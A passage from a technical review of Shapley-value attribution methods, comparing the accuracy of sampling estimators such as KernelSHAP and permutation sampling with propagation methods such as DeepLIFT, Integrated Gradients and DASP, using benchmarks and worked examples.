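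Stiller and colleagues cover the region with smooth, overlapping patches. A coalition is any part of the region, and the share of a patch inside the coalition determines how far the patch's input moves from baseline to explicand. If the coalition contains half a patch, the whole patch moves halfway. They prove that this game has an Aumann–Shapley value if the model is smooth enough. The value is a sum of integrals of the same form as Integrated Gradients. As the region is divided into smaller and smaller pieces, the Shapley values of the pieces converge to the Aumann–Shapley value. The patches correspond to the features in the earlier argument, and the pieces correspond to those features' small players.

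The proof keeps the patches fixed while the pieces shrink, but Stiller and colleagues define new patches at each resolution in their experiments, so that every grid point switches fully on or off. The theorem does not cover that sequence of games, although the Shapley values in a fluid dynamics example approached the predicted curve as the grid went from 32 to 128 points. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the method still worked well with ReLU in their tests.

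Raising an image's resolution does not by itself guarantee that Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients. Switching off a random half of the pixels in a fixed patch makes the patch speckled, while Integrated Gradients, halfway along its path, makes it half as bright. A network that first averages neighbouring pixels may respond to both in the same way, but one that detects fine texture may not.

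Stiller and colleagues also explained a binary output that was 1 when the prediction was closer to the explicand's prediction than to the baseline's, and 0 otherwise. Such an output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. Integrated Gradients therefore attributed zero to every part of the input, even though the output changed by 1 between the baseline and the explicand. The sampling methods could still estimate Shapley values, which depend only on the outputs.

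## How accurate the sampling methods are

Measuring a sampling method's error requires the exact Shapley values. Researchers get them either by running the model on every coalition, which works for about 20 features or fewer, or by explaining a model made of decision trees, for which fast exact algorithms exist. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from two benchmarks that use these approaches.

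### Boosted trees with 10, 79 and 280 features

For their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues trained a model of 100 boosted trees on each of three datasets. One model predicts diabetes progression from 10 features, another predicts death within five years from the 79 features of the health survey, and the third uses 280 features to predict how many comments a blog post will get in the next day. For each model, they took one explicand and one baseline, computed the exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP, and ran every estimator 100 times at each of several sample sizes. The table gives the estimators' variances with 10,000 sampled coalitions.

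| Method | Diabetes (10) | Health survey (79) | Blog (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.14 | 0.01606 | 2,660 |
| Paired permutation sampling | 1.08 | 0.00278 | 886 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.79 | 0.01713 | 10,601 |
| Paired KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.00209 | 820 |
| IME | 2.56 | 0.02974 | 5,269 |
| Paired IME | 2.16 | 0.00532 | 1,798 |
| Adaptive IME | 2.10 | 0.00981 | 680 |

The three models predict different quantities, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

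Nearly all of the error is variance. The measured squared biases are above zero, but even an unbiased method would have a nonzero value because the average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of a single run. For KernelSHAP on the health survey, this remaining variance alone would produce a squared bias of about 0.00017, and the measured value was 0.00022. Owen sampling, which uses a fixed grid of inclusion probabilities, was an exception at small budgets. With 500 coalitions, its squared bias on the health survey was 0.016, about 15 times what chance would produce.

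Pairing reduced KernelSHAP's variance by a factor of 8 on the health survey and 13 on the blog data, but by only a quarter on the diabetes data. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that pairing removes the error from pairwise interactions, so the small gain on the diabetes data suggests that most of the error there comes from interactions among three or more features. Sampling is unnecessary for the diabetes data, however, because its 10 features have only 1,024 coalitions.

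IME is normally the least efficient of these methods because it draws separate orders for each feature. Adaptive sampling reduced its variance by a factor of 1.2 with 10 features, 3 with 79 and nearly 8 with 280. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain grows because models with many features tend to have more features that barely matter or do not interact with others, and adaptive sampling uses few runs on those.

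Adaptive IME needs a fairly large budget to outperform paired KernelSHAP. On the blog data with 5,000 coalitions, its variance was 2,480, compared with 1,777 for paired KernelSHAP. Adaptive IME had the lower variance with 10,000 coalitions, and with 100,000 its variance was 58, compared with 77 for paired KernelSHAP. An adaptive form of Owen sampling that handles one feature at a time had an even lower variance of 41.

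Chen and colleagues added 100 irrelevant features to the diabetes model and found that the adaptive methods slowed down least, which supports their explanation. With the added features, each further random order takes 109 runs instead of 9, so the same number of runs covers about a twelfth as many orders. But the blog model may differ from this artificial case in other ways.

### Eight datasets with 12 to 101 features

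Witter and colleagues ran a broader benchmark for Regression MSR and later repeated it with a revised algorithm. The benchmark covers eight datasets and measures the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. The results below use 40 model runs per feature, or 3,160 for the health survey, and are averaged over the datasets. The square root in the last column roughly shows the error as a share of the attributions' overall size.

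| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.48 × 10⁻³ | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0% |
| Linear MSR | 5.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 4.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2% |

Tree MSR, the version of Regression MSR that uses boosted trees, had about a third of the error of Leverage SHAP and an eleventh of the error of permutation sampling. The implementations of permutation sampling and KernelSHAP came from the SHAP library.

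A few datasets dominate these averages. Two of the eight, on personal income and bicycle rentals, account for 86% of permutation sampling's total error. Within the income data, a minority of much worse results raised permutation sampling's mean error to 4.26 × 10⁻³, although three-quarters of the results were below 2.59 × 10⁻³.

Leverage SHAP had a lower mean error than permutation sampling on all eight datasets and than KernelSHAP on seven. KernelSHAP had a lower mean error than permutation sampling on six. Tree MSR had a lower mean error than Leverage SHAP on every dataset except a real-estate one, where every method's relative squared error was around 10⁻⁸.

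Tree MSR is less accurate than KernelSHAP at small budgets, around five runs per feature or fewer. With 79 features, five runs per feature gives 395 coalitions. That is little data for learning which features interact, whereas KernelSHAP's additive formula needs only 79 coefficients. Skipping cross-fitting makes Tree MSR five to eight times faster in the Shapley experiments but roughly doubles its error.

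The benchmark could favour Tree MSR on half the datasets, because the models being explained there are built from decision trees. Witter and colleagues used random forests for the four datasets with at least 30 features, where enumeration was impossible. For the four with 12 to 16 features, they explained neural networks and computed the exact values by enumeration.

| Model explained | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR | Ratio |
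|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 12 to 16 features | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 |
| Random forests, 30 to 101 features | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 |

Tree MSR's average advantage was therefore larger on the neural networks, so tree-based models cannot be the only reason for its success. But its largest gain on a single dataset, a factor of about 280, was on the health survey, where the model was a forest. Its largest gain on a neural network was a factor of 31. The type of model also varies with the number of features in the benchmark, so their effects cannot be separated. The benchmark includes no neural network with dozens of features, the case that matters most to users of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

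### Comparing methods by samples or by model runs

In Mayer and Wüthrich's game with ten players, paired permutation sampling had a clearly smaller standard deviation than paired KernelSHAP at the same sample size. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion because a sample means something different for each method. One KernelSHAP sample is a coalition and its complement, which takes two model runs. One permutation sample is an order and its reverse, which takes about 2d runs, or 20 in this game.

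An order and its reverse contain several of KernelSHAP's samples. With three features, the order 1, 2, 3 passes through {1} and {1, 2}, and its reverse passes through {3} and {2, 3}. These four coalitions form two complementary pairs. With d features, an order and its reverse contain d − 1 such pairs, plus the empty and full coalitions.

For the small ReLU network, paired permutation sampling and paired KernelSHAP both give each feature's estimate a variance of 2/9 divided by the number of samples, at least when that number is large. But after the two shared runs, each sample takes four runs with permutation sampling and only two with KernelSHAP. With T runs, the variances of the three features' estimates therefore add up to about 2.7/T for permutation sampling and 1.3/T for KernelSHAP.

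When Mayer and Wüthrich adjusted their ten-player results for the number of model runs, paired KernelSHAP also performed better. This comparison is more useful because running the model usually takes most of the time. The result agrees with the 2022 benchmark, where paired KernelSHAP had lower variance on all three datasets at 10,000 coalitions. The margin was smaller on the datasets with more features. Paired permutation sampling had 81% more variance with 10 features, 33% more with 79 and 8% more with 280.

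Without pairing, KernelSHAP can have higher variance than permutation sampling. On the blog data, its variance was four times as high. Permutation sampling also has lower variance when the budget is too small for KernelSHAP's regression. The blog data has 280 features, so the regression must determine 279 coefficients after the efficiency constraint is applied, but 500 coalitions form only 250 complementary pairs. At that budget, paired KernelSHAP's variance was over 500 million, compared with about 91,000 for ordinary permutation sampling, which can complete an order with 281 runs. At 1,000 coalitions, the paired versions of the two methods had almost equal variance.

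Mayer and Wüthrich still support the permutation version because it gives the correct total for each separate part of a model. It also helps users find those parts. In a game with nine players in three separate groups, the covariance between two players' contributions was exactly zero if they were in different groups and negative if they were in the same one. In real applications, these covariances are estimates, so users have to decide which are close enough to zero.

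### Estimating the error without the exact values

Users who need sampling do not have the exact Shapley values, but they can estimate the variance, most simply by running the method several times with different random seeds and comparing the results. If R independent runs have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√R. With permutation sampling, this wastes no computation, because averaging ten runs of 40 orders is the same as using 400 orders. However, with ten runs, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter.

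Splitting the sampling budget across several runs is riskier for KernelSHAP. Each run needs enough coalitions to solve the regression, and averaging the runs does not remove any bias present at the smaller sample size.

A single run can also provide standard errors. For paired permutation sampling, we average the estimates from each order and its reverse, then measure the spread of these averages. Treating the two orders as independent would make feature 1's standard error about 1.6 times too large in the ReLU network. It would make the standard error too small for a model in which pairing reduces accuracy, such as the three-feature majority vote.

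Mayer and Wüthrich derived a formula for the distribution of KernelSHAP's error. We can apply it by replacing its unknown averages with averages over the sampled coalitions. The formula matched the observed spread well in their four-player game with 256 samples, but the estimate can be unreliable when the sample is barely large enough for the regression. With 79 features, for example, 78 suitable pairs determine the coefficients exactly and leave no residuals, so the estimated standard error is zero even if the attributions are inaccurate.

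Covert and Lee use such estimates to decide when KernelSHAP can stop. Their rule compares the largest standard error of any feature with the gap between the largest and smallest attributions, and stops when the ratio falls below a threshold t, such as 1%:

$$\max_i \widehat{\mathrm{SE}}_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

Because the rule uses a ratio, it does not depend on the units of the model's output. The ratio can also be used to estimate how many more samples are needed, since standard errors fall in proportion to 1/√n. If the ratio is r after n samples, reaching a target of t should take about n(r/t)² samples in total.

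In the ReLU network, the attributions range from −11/6 to 19/6, a gap of 5, so a threshold of 1% requires a standard error below 0.05. After 20 pairs of coalitions, paired KernelSHAP has a standard error of about 0.105, or 2.1% of the gap. The forecast for reaching the threshold is therefore 20 × 2.1², or about 89 pairs. This is far too high, because the network has only eight coalitions and eight runs give the exact answer. The forecast shows a weakness of standard errors that assume sampling with replacement, which never reach zero even after the sample has covered every coalition.

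*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) presents a version of KernelSHAP that never draws the same coalition twice. It sets how many coalitions of each size to draw, then chooses them at random within each size and includes their complements.

To estimate the variance, he uses a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the original sample, recomputing the attributions each time and measuring their spread. An ordinary bootstrap would leave out some coalitions and repeat others even when the original sample contained all of them, so it would report an error where there is none. Aanes's "Symmetric bootstrap" uses each sampled coalition zero, one or two times. If the sample contains n of the N coalitions of a given size, the probabilities are

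$$P(0)=P(2)=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\frac nN\Bigr),\qquad P(1)=\frac nN$$

In each bootstrap sample, the number of times a coalition appears has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 − n/N, where n is the number of coalitions originally sampled and N is the total number. With 20 of 40 coalitions, for example, each bootstrap sample leaves out five of the 20, uses ten once and uses five twice. The variance falls to zero when all N coalitions have been sampled. The bootstrap reuses the outputs already computed, so it needs no new model runs.

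Aanes tested the method on a life-expectancy dataset by comparing the bootstrap estimates of the spread with the actual spread over 300 repeated runs. With 16 features and 402 of the 65,536 coalitions, the estimates were very close to the actual spread. The built-in bootstrap of shapr, a software package for conditional Shapley values, underestimated the spread for most features. With 5 features and 16 of the 32 coalitions, the Symmetric bootstrap sometimes slightly underestimated the spread, while shapr's sometimes slightly overestimated it. In this smaller study, he had to discard about 16 of every 300 new samples because they did not determine all the coefficients.

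The attributions were about as accurate as shapr's, so the benefit is a better estimate of the error. The evidence is limited to one dataset and a linear model, and the results could differ in an application with strong interactions.

### Why the ranking can remain uncertain

A small standard error does not guarantee the right order of features, because the order depends on the gaps between attributions. Suppose the attributions of a model range from 0 to 1 and each has a standard error of 0.01. This just reaches the 1% threshold. If two features have true values of 0.30 and 0.29 and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

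$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}\approx0.014$$

The gap is 0.7 times this standard error, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is a 24% chance that the estimates rank the features in the wrong order. The chance is higher if the errors tend to go in opposite directions, as they do on average in permutation sampling.

This problem gets worse with more features. If 79 attributions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, neighbours differ by about 0.013. With the same standard errors, each neighbouring pair has about an 18% chance of being misordered, so on average about 14 of the 78 pairs would be. Real attributions often cluster near zero, where the gaps are even smaller.

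For a 95% confidence interval for the difference between 0.30 and 0.29 to exclude zero, the gap of 0.01 must exceed about 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Each attribution's standard error would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0036, which takes nearly eight times as many runs. A gap half as large would require four times as many runs as that. If two features have equal Shapley values, no amount of sampling can rank them.

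Users who care about the ranking should therefore estimate the error of the difference between the attributions they want to compare. With permutation sampling, they can subtract one feature's contribution from the other's in each sampled order, or in each averaged pair of orders, and compute the standard error of these differences. This accounts for the covariance and needs no further model runs. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the sample does not show which feature ranks higher, even if each attribution has a small standard error.

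## How far DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are from exact Shapley values

More runs reduce the error of sampling but not the bias of DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, so sampling eventually becomes more accurate than either method, unless that method has no bias. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the bias, which researchers have measured on only a few networks.

### When sampling overtakes propagation

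Let B² be the squared bias of a propagation method, summed over the features, and let V be the sum of the features' variances over single random orders. The expected squared error of m independent orders is V/m, so permutation sampling is more accurate on average when

$$m>\frac{V}{B^2}$$

In the running example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) with a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (4, 2, 3), the variances of the three features' contributions in a single random order add up to V = 3.5. Averaging each order with its reverse reduces that sum to 2/3.

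| Method | Squared error | Random orders for the same error | Reversed pairs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale and Integrated Gradients | 13/6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| RevealCancel | 1/6 | 21 | 4 |

Two random orders therefore give a more accurate estimate than Rescale on average, but it takes more than 21 to be more accurate than RevealCancel. The average of two random orders is closer to the Shapley values than Rescale 58% of the time, equally close 31% of the time and further away 11% of the time. They can be equally close because half of the six possible orders give exactly Rescale's attributions of (4, 2, −3).

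A larger Rescale error does not necessarily mean that sampling needs fewer orders to do better. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with an explicand of (1001, 1000), Rescale's squared error is 500,000, but V is also 500,000, so sampling again needs two orders to do better. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1, Rescale is exact, while the expected squared error of sampling stays above zero for any number of independent orders.

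With three features, running all eight coalitions takes less computation than sampling 21 orders, but the comparison matters for larger models. If a network with 79 features had the same ratios of variance to squared bias, sampling would need 158 runs to beat Rescale and 1,640 to match RevealCancel. DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The ratios may not carry over, so they have to be measured on real networks.

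### DASP: passing averages through the network

The main experiment, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019), compared DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with sampling and with the paper's own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). Like stratified sampling, DASP averages over coalition sizes, but for each size it estimates the network's mean output over all coalitions in one pass instead of sampling them.

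For feature i and a baseline of zeros, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a coalition size k from 0 to d − 1, and consider a random coalition of k of the other d − 1 features.
2. For each unit in the first layer, compute the mean and variance of the sum it receives. If the other features' contributions to that sum have mean μ and variance σ², a random k of them add up to a mean of kμ and a variance of kσ²(d − 1 − k)/(d − 2).
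3. Treat the sum as normally distributed and pass its mean and variance through the remaining layers to the output.
4. Add feature i's own contribution to the means in the first layer and repeat the pass.
5. Subtract the first output mean from the second. Average these differences over the coalition sizes.

The variance formula in the printed algorithm uses d instead of d − 1 as the number of other features, so it gives a nonzero variance even when k = d − 1 and only one coalition is possible.

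Linear layers are easy to handle, because means pass through the weights and variances through the squared weights. A ReLU that receives a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a mean output of

$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,n\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is its density. A similar formula gives the variance.

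For feature 1 in the running example, the sizes k = 0 and k = 2 involve no uncertainty and give the correct contributions of 4 and 3. At k = 1, the other feature contributes either 2 or −3, so the sum has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The normal approximation gives mean outputs of 0.77 without feature 1 and 3.59 with it, while the correct means are 1 and 3.5. The estimated contribution is therefore 2.82 instead of 2.5, and feature 1's attribution is 3.27 instead of 3.17.

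With the corrected variance, DASP gives attributions of (3.27, 1.78, −1.87). The squared error is about 0.025, a seventh of RevealCancel's, and permutation sampling needs about 141 random orders or 27 reversed pairs to match it. But the attributions add up to 3.18 instead of 3, because DASP approximates each mean separately and so doesn't guarantee efficiency.

This error is a bias, and using every coalition size does not remove it. Deeper networks add another source of bias because DASP treats the units in a layer as independent. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value and the next unit computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The true output is always 0, but DASP computes a positive mean if the hidden units vary, because it treats their difference as random. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that DASP is not guaranteed to recover the exact values.

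They count d evaluations for each feature, or d² in total, which is 6,241 for 79 features and 614,656 for a 784-pixel image. Using only K evenly spaced coalition sizes reduces the total to Kd. They double DASP's count in their comparisons because a pass that carries both means and variances takes about twice as much work as an ordinary one. In 2019, Chen and colleagues noted that DASP needs many more evaluations than DeepSHAP but targets the same values, so it could serve as one component of their framework.

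### The comparison on three networks

Ancona and colleagues used three tasks, with a baseline of zeros.

| Task | Network | Features | Reference Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | Fully connected | 18 | Exact for 100 inputs, from 262,144 runs each |
| Patterns in DNA | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | 200 | Sampled for 50 inputs, about 800,000 iterations each |
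| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 784 | Sampled for 50 images, about 6 million runs in four hours |

They measured the root mean squared error of the attributions and the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order. They also tested occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in the output. They didn't need to test DeepSHAP separately, because with a single baseline of zeros it is the same as Rescale.

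The paper plots its results but doesn't tabulate them. On the Parkinson's data, DASP was closer to the exact values than DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, even with only a few coalition sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP eventually became more accurate than DASP, but needed many more evaluations. On the digits, DASP was also clearly more accurate than the other biased methods.

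Shrikumar and colleagues had preferred a mixture of rules that uses RevealCancel only on the fully connected layer. On the DNA task, this mixture also came closer to the Shapley values than any other backward method. RevealCancel can thus be more accurate at a single unit and still give worse attributions for the whole network, where errors from different layers combine.

Part of the measured error of Integrated Gradients comes from its different target, the Aumann–Shapley value.

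On the digits, KernelSHAP did worse than permutation sampling. Ancona and colleagues suspect that its assumption of linearity is the cause, but KernelSHAP converges to the exact Shapley values for any model. Sampling error is a more likely cause, as it is on the blog data, which has 280 features.

The reference values for the two larger networks also contain sampling error. If each iteration on the DNA task was one run of the network, 800,000 iterations amount to about 4,000 orders, and each feature's standard error is σ_i/63. This is small enough to separate methods with large biases. The main limitation is that the experiment covers three small networks and one baseline.

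### A test of RevealCancel on one unit

Chen and colleagues compared DeepLIFT's rules with exact Shapley values in their 2019 paper, but only for a single unit:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$$

They used a baseline of zero and 100 explicands whose features were random whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. They compared Rescale, RevealCancel and a variant called RevealCancel-Mean by the mean absolute difference from the exact values. RevealCancel-Mean was much more accurate than Rescale and modestly more accurate than RevealCancel, without increasing the order of the computation. They plotted the differences for individual explicands but did not give average errors.

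The 2019 paper does not define the variant, but the name fits the rule in the 2022 paper that splits the inputs at their mean contribution instead of at zero. This can help when all contributions have the same sign. Suppose they are −900, −100, −100 and −100, and any one of them turns the unit off. Each feature then has an exact Shapley value of −25. RevealCancel puts all four in one group and gives −75 to the first and −8.3 to each of the others. Splitting at the mean of −300 separates the first feature from the rest and gives −50 to the first and −16.7 to each of the others, which reduces the mean absolute error from 25 to 12.5.

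This variant can also make the attributions worse. If the contributions are 1,000, 200, 200 and −400, their mean is 250, so the variant groups the two small positive contributions with the negative one. These three sum to zero, which hides the coalitions that turn the unit off. The mean absolute error is then 46, compared with 33 for RevealCancel.

The test is weak evidence about whole networks. It has only one unit, so it omits one of DeepLIFT's main sources of error, which is joining layers. All four weights are 1, and the features are independent and equally spread, unlike the inputs to a hidden unit in a trained network. The Rescale result also applies to Integrated Gradients only because the test has a single unit.

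### Networks designed for exact Shapley values

Another approach is to build a network whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, construct such networks, called ShapNets, from small modules. Each module contains an ordinary neural network that sees only a few features, usually two to four. With two features and a baseline of (r₁, r₂), the module runs its inner network g on four inputs and gives feature 1

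$$\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1,x_2)-g(r_1,x_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(x_1,r_2)-g(r_1,r_2)\bigr]$$

A shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many modules. Shapley values are additive, so summing a feature's Shapley values across the modules gives its exact Shapley value for the network. However, the network cannot represent an interaction among more features than a single module takes as input. A shallow ShapNet with two-feature modules could not reproduce the running example at every coalition, because the example's value function includes an interaction among all three features.

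A deep ShapNet passes each layer's attributions to the next layer as inputs, which lets features in different modules interact. Four layers of eight two-feature modules are enough to connect all 16 features in a 16-feature input. But joining the layers means the final attributions are no longer exact Shapley values, as in DeepLIFT. Wang and colleagues prove only that the attributions add up correctly and that a feature equal to its baseline gets zero.

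ShapNets need roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs used in the earlier baseline test, a deep ShapNet classified 82.1% of images correctly. A comparable convolutional network reached 80.0%, and the best model at the time reached 99.7%.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far DeepSHAP is from the Shapley values of their trained networks. They divided the mean absolute error per feature by the total change in the output. By this measure, Rescale's error in the running example is 0.26 and RevealCancel's is 0.07.

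| Network explained | Its own attributions | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, yeast data (8 features) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.516 | 0.013 |
| Deep, yeast data (8 features) | 0.050 | 0.307 | 0.015 |
| Shallow, breast cancer data (30 features) | 0.0001 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| Deep, breast cancer data (30 features) | 0.017 | 0.120 | 0.037 |

KernelSHAP was more accurate than DeepSHAP on all four with only 77 samples. In a separate timing test on untrained networks with 16 features, KernelSHAP took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as DeepSHAP, so when there are few features, sampling can become more accurate than propagation without taking much longer. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret, since the total change in the output can be close to zero even when individual attributions are large. The reference values for the breast cancer data are themselves KernelSHAP estimates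 from 65,536 samples. ShapNets are unusual networks, and DeepSHAP may do better on ordinary ones.

A later design, *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), allows larger interactions. Each hidden unit is active only if every feature in its group is present. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so splitting each unit's contribution equally among the features in its group gives the exact Shapley values after one forward pass. This is the same division into teams as in the first worked example, but built into the network. Neither design can explain an ordinary network that has already been trained.

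### Measurements on newer networks

Few researchers have measured these errors on newer networks, and measurements of DeepLIFT on transformers are especially hard to find. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that Shapley-based methods score best across its evaluation metrics, followed by gradient-based ones. This ranking does not show how far the methods are from exact Shapley values.

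In 2026, Stiller and colleagues directly compared Integrated Gradients with estimated Shapley values on neural operators, which are networks that predict physical systems on a grid. They divided the input into 64 regions and estimated the reference Shapley values with Regression MSR, using 300,000 runs for most systems and 50,000 for the airfoil. The figures below are median relative errors. Relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the reference attribution vector, so a method that attributed zero to every region would score 1.

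| System | Integrated Gradients, relative error | Integrated Gradients, correlation | KernelSHAP, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in two dimensions | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| Burgers' equation (a simple fluid model) | 0.043 | 0.999 | 0.049 |
| Flow through porous material | 0.155 | 0.993 | 0.041 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 0.415 | 0.916 | 0.130 |
| Shallow water | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.258 |
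| Flow past an airfoil | 1.004 | 0.727 | 0.212 |
| Reacting chemicals | 2.564 | 0.733 | 0.422 |

Integrated Gradients used 50 points on the line, and KernelSHAP used 1,024 runs. They were about equally accurate for the first two systems, which Stiller and colleagues explain by the games being close to additive. For the reacting chemicals, Integrated Gradients found much of the pattern but got the sizes so wrong that attributing zero everywhere would have given a smaller error.

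More points did not solve the problem. In a further test with 256 regions, Stiller and colleagues used as many as 256 points. For shallow water and the reacting chemicals, the attributions still predicted the outputs of random coalitions less well than OperatorSHAP's did. OperatorSHAP is a network they had trained to predict Shapley values. With 64 regions, its relative error was 0.093 for shallow water and 0.208 for the reacting chemicals. It explains an input in one pass, but training it is worthwhile only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the system and the sampling method it replaces.

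Sampling can also be inaccurate on finer grids. With 1,024 regions and 2,048 runs, KernelSHAP's relative error for Burgers' equation was 28, compared with 0.32 for Integrated Gradients. The reference values also become less reliable as the grid gets finer. For heat in two dimensions with 256 regions, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both differed from the reference by 0.117. Both methods are exact for additive models, and this game is almost additive, so most of that difference probably comes from error in the reference.

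## Sampling against propagation on stacked models

In a stacked model, the output of one model is the input of another. In a common design, the values of a trained neural network's last hidden layer are the inputs to boosted decision trees. A tree's output is constant except for jumps at its splits, so gradient methods cannot pass credit back through it. TreeSHAP can explain the trees, but only in terms of the network's hidden values, which users cannot interpret. KernelSHAP and IME need only inputs and outputs, so they work on the whole stack without modification. Stacked models are therefore a natural test case for comparing sampling with propagation, provided that propagation can pass credit back through the trees.

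### The generalised rescale rule

The generalised Rescale rule passes credit back from layer to layer, and it works the same way when each stage is a whole model. Chen and colleagues start at the last model and work backwards. At each step, they divide the credit of each of a model's outputs among its inputs, in proportion to the inputs' attributions within that model. They compute these attributions with TreeSHAP for trees, Rescale for networks and the exact formula for linear models.

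For example, suppose a network passes two values to a tree:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3),\qquad u_2=x_2+x_3$$

The tree returns 12 if u₁ is above 2.5 and u₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zeros and an explicand of (4, 2, 3), u₁ rises from 0 to 3, u₂ from 0 to 5 and the output from 0 to 12. Raising only one of u₁ and u₂ leaves the output at 0, so TreeSHAP gives each 6. Rescale divides these shares among the three inputs, u₁'s as (8, 4, −6) and u₂'s as (0, 2.4, 3.6), for a total of (8, 6.4, −2.4).

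The exact Shapley values are (6, 6, 0), because the output is 12 whenever features 1 and 2 are both present and feature 3 never changes it. TreeSHAP is exact for the tree, but it treats u₁ and u₂ as separate players even though features 2 and 3 affect both. Integrated Gradients would give all three features zero.

### An LSTM feeding boosted trees

Chen and colleagues first tested the idea in 2019 on simulated data with 1,000 rows and 60 features in 20 groups of three. Features had a correlation of 0.99 within each group and none between groups. The label was the sum of one feature from each group, plus a little noise. An LSTM, a neural network that processes its inputs in sequence, turned the features into new ones for XGBoost.

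DeepSHAP used TreeSHAP for the trees and Rescale for the LSTM. The 2019 paper does not describe how DeepSHAP handled the products in the LSTM's gates. All the methods used the same 20 background samples, which Chen and colleagues chose by k-means clustering.

The sample sizes for IME and KernelSHAP were chosen by explaining one prediction repeatedly and measuring how much the tenth-largest absolute attribution varied. IME was judged to have converged at 4,000 samples and KernelSHAP at 2,000. This is a loose criterion, since one stable attribution does not guarantee that the others are stable or in the right order. At least 20 features matter to the label here, so many of the relevant ones rank below tenth.

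They then compared the methods with an ablation test:

1. Replace every feature with its mean.
2. For each row, restore the features one at a time, from the largest absolute attribution to the smallest.
3. After each step, compute R², the share of the variation in the labels that the model's predictions account for.

A good ranking should make R² rise quickly. It did so for all three methods, and DeepSHAP scored slightly higher than the other two.

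Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in the sampled estimates was part of the reason. This is plausible because noise can easily reorder features of similar importance, but they did not test it by running the samplers for longer. DeepSHAP's bias could also have helped it. The labels were a linear function of the features, and Rescale passes credit back as if the network were linear. The resulting errors may have moved DeepSHAP's ranking away from the stacked model's own Shapley values and towards the features that determine the labels, which would improve its R² score.

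### Digits, mortality and credit

In the 2022 sequel, Chen and colleagues called the method Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP) and tested it on three more pipelines. For the first, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then removed its output layer and fed the truncated network's 100 outputs to boosted trees, which recognised zeros with 99.8% accuracy. Each sampling method had 100,000 samples, and every method used the same 100 baseline images. For the ablation test, they replaced the top 10% of positively or negatively attributed pixels with their baseline means. They repeated the test 20 times, with five random images each time.

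KernelSHAP's attributions looked like those of G-DeepSHAP and IME for some images but not others. Chen and colleagues note in a footnote to the preprint that the software's default regularisation could be responsible. Regularisation shrinks coefficients or sets them to zero, so the fit no longer converges to the Shapley values. KernelSHAP's weaker score may therefore be partly due to this setting rather than to sampling in general.

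The second pipeline explains a model's loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Boosted trees predict deaths from health survey data, and the loss is an additional stage whose only input is that prediction. For each baseline, G-DeepSHAP multiplies the TreeSHAP attributions by the ratio of the change in the loss to the change in the prediction. With one baseline, this only rescales the attributions or flips their signs. Averaging over 1,000 baselines can also change their order.

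Loss attributions can reveal errors in the data. Chen and colleagues converted weights from kilograms to pounds in two rounds of the survey, but the model still processed them as kilograms. Greater weight lowered the predicted risk, so the model gave people who later died too high a chance of survival. For those people, weight's contribution to the loss rose visibly. Among survivors, the same error made the predictions look better, and the loss attributions did not clearly expose it.

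The third pipeline is modeled on a lender's. Boosted trees compute a "fraud" score from three features, and a neural network computes a "credit" score from nine others. A bank's boosted trees combine both scores with ten further features to predict whether an applicant will repay. The data come from real applicants for home equity loans, but Chen and colleagues simulated the division of the pipeline between companies and trained both scoring models to predict repayment.

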